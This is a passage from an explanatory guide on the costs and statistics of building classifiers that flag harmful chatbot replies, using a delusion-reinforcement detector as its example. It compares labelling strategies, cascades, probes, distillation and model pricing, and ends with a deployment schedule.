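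Comparing two groups is harder still. If the detector flags three of 30 harmless replies for one group and six of 30 for another, the second rate looks twice as high, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to 28 percentage points. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, the team needs about 200 harmless replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 from each. Comparing recall would take a similar number of violations from each group, and the team has only 40 in total.

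A small test is more informative if it uses the same replies for each group and changes only the words that name the group. Suppose the detector flags 3 of 30 harmless replies that mention one religion and 9 of 30 that mention another. If these are 60 unrelated replies, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If they are the same 30 replies with only the religion changed, and the nine flagged include the original three, then six verdicts changed, all in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would match with probability 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. But such a test covers only the words the team thinks to swap, and can't show how the detector handles the way members of each religion write.

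### Should contested labels be averaged?

When labellers disagree about values, more labels don't settle the matter, so teams usually take the majority view or write a rule. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions forced labellers to rely on their own judgement, and that the inconsistent labels made the model harder to train. They made the instructions more precise and held regular sessions on unclear cases. A single rule also holds everyone to the same standard, which users can read and object to. Under this approach, a labeller's departure from the rule counts as a mistake.

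One reason to keep each labeller's answers separate is that a majority vote can outvote a minority who see a harm that others miss. Suppose a fifth of labellers belong to a group that a kind of post insults, and only they recognise the insult. If three labellers are chosen at random for each post, members of the group form a majority only 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = about 10% of the time, so the vote will label about 90% of such posts harmless. Markov and colleagues also acknowledge this problem, and describe a method that learns from each labeller's answers separately. It did at least as well as training on combined labels, and its uncertainty matched real disagreement between people.

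Sap and colleagues studied raters' beliefs and concluded that reducing labels to a majority vote is inadequate. But their results also show that raters with racist beliefs have a distinct perspective, so keeping every label preserves prejudice along with experience. Someone still has to decide how much weight each view gets. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected image safety ratings from demographically diverse people, which allows comparisons by ethnicity and gender but doesn't settle whose rating should prevail.

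A detector could avoid choosing by adapting to each user. Kath and colleagues' system gave GPT-3.5 a profile of the user's psychological traits, which improved its F1 at predicting what that person would find harmful by 1.5–4.4%. But the system changed its verdict in up to 9% of cases where a profane message conflicted with the profile. Adapting to the user would work poorly for delusions, because the people most at risk may see nothing wrong with the reply.

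The disagreement is partly about what the labels are for. A single answer makes sense if labelers are judging whether a reply breaks a written rule, but different people can give different correct answers about whether it would hurt or mislead someone. A team can store each person's label and reasons and decide later how to combine them, but it can't recover individual views from an average. If one of three psychiatrists thinks the reply to the widow reinforces a delusion, the team could send similar replies to a reviewer who knows her community instead of blocking them automatically.

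## What does each approach cost, and how are they combined?

A team pays for a detector in several ways:

> total cost = writing the policy + labels + training + (items × running cost per item) + (misses × harm per miss) + (false alarms × cost per false alarm)

The first three costs are mostly up-front, while the others grow with traffic. The harm from a reply that deepens someone's delusion is hard to quantify, but leaving harmful replies the classifier misses out of the total counts their harm as zero.

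Waiting for a better detector also lets violations through. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day and 400 of them violate the policy. A rough detector that catches 60% of violations from the first day will catch 6,720 in four weeks. A team that spends those weeks building a detector with 90% recall catches none, and needs another 56 days after release to catch up. It makes more sense to release the rough detector and replace it later.

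### Label more or review more?

Lawyers face a similar trade-off when they search a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They label some documents to train a model, which ranks the rest. At some point they can stop training and have cheaper reviewers read down the ranking. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, modelled the cost of finding a fixed share of the relevant documents, such as 80%. If relevant and irrelevant documents cost the same to read, the model reduces to:

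> total cost = α × training labels + β × documents reviewed afterwards

If a training label costs α and an ordinary review costs β, another batch of labels saves money only if each label removes, on average, more than α ÷ β documents from the later review. For example, if a label costs ten times as much as a review, a batch of 200 labels must eliminate more than 2,000 reviews.

In one test at that price ratio, stopping after about 1,800 training labels cost 41% less than continuing to 4,000. When the two prices were equal, training until the end was cheapest, because each labelled document also counted as reviewed.

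For the delusion detector, psychiatrists would supply the training labels and ordinary moderators would review flagged replies. Suppose each label costs as much as ten reviews, and 5,000 more labels would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. At a million replies a day, that would save 5,000 reviews a day and recover the cost of the labels in ten days. At 10,000 replies a day, recovering the cost would take 1,000 days.

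The extra labels also have to keep improving the detector. When Yang and colleagues applied the model to abusive comments, letting the classifier choose the training items reduced the total cost of reaching 80% recall by 20–55%. But for typical rare categories, the total cost stopped falling after about 4,400 labels. Their classifiers were very simple, so a modern one would probably reach that point with fewer labels.

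Labels for testing also add to the cost. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) found that a larger test sample helped reviewers stop closer to the cheapest point, but made every possible stopping point more expensive.

### When does a small classifier pay off?

Suppose a small classifier needs 5,000 labels, which cost $5,000, and then costs $0.00001 per reply to run, compared with $0.001 for a prompted model. Then:

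> break-even = 5,000 ÷ (0.001 − 0.00001) ≈ 5.05 million replies

A chatbot that sends a million replies a day reaches that number, about five million, in five days. One that sends 10,000 a day needs almost 17 months, and the policy will probably have changed by then. If a policy change makes a fifth of the labels wrong, replacing them costs another $1,000 and raises the number of replies needed by about a million.

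The result depends heavily on the price of the prompted model. Suppose each reply takes 2,000 tokens of input, including the policy and recent messages, and 300 tokens of output. The table's GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's price list, and its price for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading model, comes from the *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models.

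| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per reply | Break-even, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.075 / $0.30 | $0.00024 | 22 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | 15 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | 715,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.035 | 143,000 |

Prices can also change quickly. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. With the same token counts, the cut raised the break-even point from about 1.3 million replies to 6.7 million.

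Long conversations cost more. With 10,000 tokens of input, GPT-6 Luna costs slightly over $0.001 per reply, close to the original assumption. A long policy adds less to the cost than a conversation of the same length, because the team sends the same policy every time and OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has stored from an earlier request.

The price of a label is even less certain than the price of the model. Crowd labels for the election posts cost an estimated 13 cents each. At that price, 5,000 labels cost $650, and the original break-even point falls to about 660,000 replies. A psychiatrist who charges $200 an hour and labels one conversation a minute costs $3.33 per label, which raises the break-even point to about 17 million replies. Paying an engineer to train and maintain the classifier would raise it further.

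### False alarms can cost more than computing

The break-even calculation assumes that both detectors make equally good decisions. Suppose the small classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the prompted model 0.5%, and each flag takes 25 cents' worth of a person's time to review. The small classifier then saves $0.99 in computing per 1,000 replies but adds about $1.25 in reviewing, so it costs more overall however many replies the chatbot sends.

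At these prices, the small classifier's false positive rate can be at most about 0.4 percentage points higher than the prompted model's. A team should compare the two on ordinary traffic before it calculates savings. If the system blocks flagged replies automatically, without human review, false alarms deprive users of harmless replies instead of adding to review costs.

### Putting a cheap detector first

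A cascade avoids having to choose one detector. A cheap first stage reads everything, and a slower, more accurate model reads only what the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per item, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *r* of items:

> cost per item = *c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂

> recall = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on the violations it receives

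The second factor can't exceed 1, so the cascade can't have higher recall than its first stage. Suppose the first stage passes on 5% of a million replies, including 95% of the 400 violations, and the second stage catches 90% of the violations it receives.

| | Large model on every reply | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the large model reads | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Running cost | $1,000 | $60 |
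| Violations caught | 360 | 342 |

The cascade saves $940 but misses 18 more violations, a saving of about $52 per extra miss. Many teams would consider that a bad trade when the harm is serious. If a lower threshold let the first stage send 20% of replies, including 99% of violations, to the next stage, the cascade would cost $210 and catch 356 violations.

Improving the second stage won't catch violations that the first stage clears, so the team also needs to check cleared replies. Sending a random 1% of them to the large model would cost about $9.50 a day but would turn up only one missed violation every five days on average. Sampling more replies that score just below the threshold, where missed violations are most likely, would find them sooner.

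OpenAI says it uses cascades for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content on the subject, and its internal Safety Reasoner then judges that content against a detailed policy. After launching a new model, OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in real use. In some launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total compute.

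OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for its result. This could suit the delusion detector, because the harm usually builds up over many messages. The user might see one bad reply, but the system could still change the chatbot's next one. Background checking would be a poor choice where a single answer can do serious damage, such as instructions for making a weapon.

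Kramár and colleagues combined an activation probe and a prompted Gemini model in a cascade to detect cyberattack requests. The probe cleared low-scoring prompts, flagged high-scoring ones, and passed only those in between to Gemini. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone. They also found a setting that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

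Past a certain point, passing more prompts to the large model, Gemini, made the results worse. This can happen because Gemini also makes mistakes, including on some prompts that the probe classifies correctly with high confidence. The error bars were wide, though, and the measure counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. A team that cares more about misses might need to pass more prompts to Gemini.

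The first stage's compute limits how much a cascade can save. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute per item as the second and passed on 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade would therefore use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, or about 2.3 times less. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. They report that the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier design, but that figure includes other improvements. Using a probe that reads the chatbot's own activations removes most of the remaining compute.

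A team without access to activations can use a small text classifier first. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends compact classifiers as a permanent first filter but reports that large models are still better at judging replies, handling several languages and resolving ambiguous cases that depend on long context. The delusion detector has to do all of these, so its first stage should probably pass a large share of cases to the next stage. Majhi and Gupta (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found that simple word-based classifiers matched larger models on familiar kinds of jailbreak at about a fifth of the cost, but a newly identified harm is less likely to resemble the training data.

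### Making the detectors themselves cheaper

A policy-reading model spends most of its time on each item writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues built LPG to shorten that step. They first trained a teacher model to write an analysis of the user's intent, an analysis of the relevant rules, and a verdict. The final model still reads the policy for each item, but it replaces the two analyses with ten internal vectors and writes only the verdict and the numbers of the violated rules.

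LPG took 0.75 seconds per item on average, about 11 times faster than a Qwen3 model of the same size that writes out its reasoning, which took 8.4 seconds. LPG was only about five times faster than a version of itself that wrote out its reasoning, and that version was about one point more accurate. Two models of the same size that answer without reasoning took about 0.24 seconds but were less accurate on average. Li and colleagues timed one item at a time, so the speed-ups could differ on a server that processes many at once.

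LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy across two benchmarks, scoring 96.9% on one and 72.2% on a harder one, where the older DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. Both benchmarks resembled LPG's training data. LPG is therefore a promising way to reduce cost, but it doesn't solve the problem of applying an unfamiliar policy accurately.

If the policy is stable, a much smaller model can learn it from labels. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, which took 7.9 hours on a modest graphics card. They then trained small classifiers that run on an ordinary computer processor.

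| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

One desktop computer that takes 24 milliseconds per short prompt could check about 3.5 million a day. At the assumed price of $0.00001 per item, that comes to $35 a day, which is probably more than the computer would actually cost to run.

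DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than its teacher partly because it flagged more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless. It flagged 10% of harmless prompts, which would be far too many if it made the final decision on a rare harm, though many of the harmless test prompts were chosen to look harmful. As the first stage of a cascade, it would limit the cascade's recall to 77% unless the team lowered its threshold.

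Giving more weight to mistakes on rare categories was the only part of the recipe that clearly mattered. Without it, a small test network caught 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%. Every model, regardless of size and including the teacher, did badly on "harmful advice", which da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame on the category's vague definition. The recipe also handles only English prompts, and its teacher already covered most of the harms. For delusions, the team would need a teacher model that can read a policy, and training examples that include the earlier conversation.

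### The approaches side by side

The times below are rough estimates for a small team that already has access to its traffic. "High" running cost means a large model reads every item.

| Approach | Labels needed | First version | Running cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 50–100, for checking | Hours | High | Misreads exceptions, or follows the model's own idea of harm |
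| Examples in the prompt | 4–12 more | Hours | High | Treats extreme examples as typical |
| Prompt-tuning | About 80, plus several hundred for choosing settings | Days | High | Depends on which examples the team has |
| Activation probe | Ten or more positives and many negatives | Days | Very low on the team's own chatbot | Reacts to single words |
| Fine-tuning a small classifier | Thousands | Weeks | Low | Goes out of date when the policy changes |
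| Active learning | Hundreds to thousands per round | Days per round | Depends on the final detector | Misses harms that the first model can't see |
| Weak supervision | Tens to hundreds, for checking rules | Days to weeks | Low | Rules share mistakes and miss implied meaning |
| Labels from a language model | A gold set, plus checks of flagged items | Days | Low | The student learns the teacher's consistent mistakes |
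| Generated examples | None for training, but real items for thresholds | Days | Low | Learns the generator's style, or misses cases nobody listed |
| Cascade | Enough to set the first threshold | Days, once both stages exist | Low | Loses every violation that the first stage clears |

### A schedule for the delusion detector

On the first day, the psychiatrists and a policy writer draft the policy and label about 50 replies, including fiction and sympathetic replies that don't confirm a belief. They run a prompted model on these and rewrite the rules that cause disagreements. By the afternoon, the model can score 100,000 real replies for about $100. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 1,040 replies, including 36 violations, and one person could read them in about nine hours. Because so few of the flagged replies would be violations, the model should send them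 to people instead of blocking them.

**In the first week**, the team continues until people have labelled 5,000 flagged replies, which takes about 42 hours and should yield roughly 175 violations. It also searches for each type of delusion the psychiatrists know about. The team puts violations from user reports in the test set and trains a probe on the others, along with generated matched pairs and many ordinary replies. For now, the probe scores every reply but clears none, so the team can see which violations it would have cleared.

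In the third month, the next step depends on traffic. At a million replies a day, the prompted model would have cost about $90,000 over 90 days, compared with $5,400 for the cascade in the earlier example. The probe should be clearing most replies by then. If the policy has stayed the same for several weeks, the team can also train a small classifier and run it alongside the existing detector. Before switching, they can compare the two detectors' errors for each language and type of delusion.

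At 10,000 replies a day, the prompted model would have cost only $900. The team can keep using it and spend its money on fresh labels.
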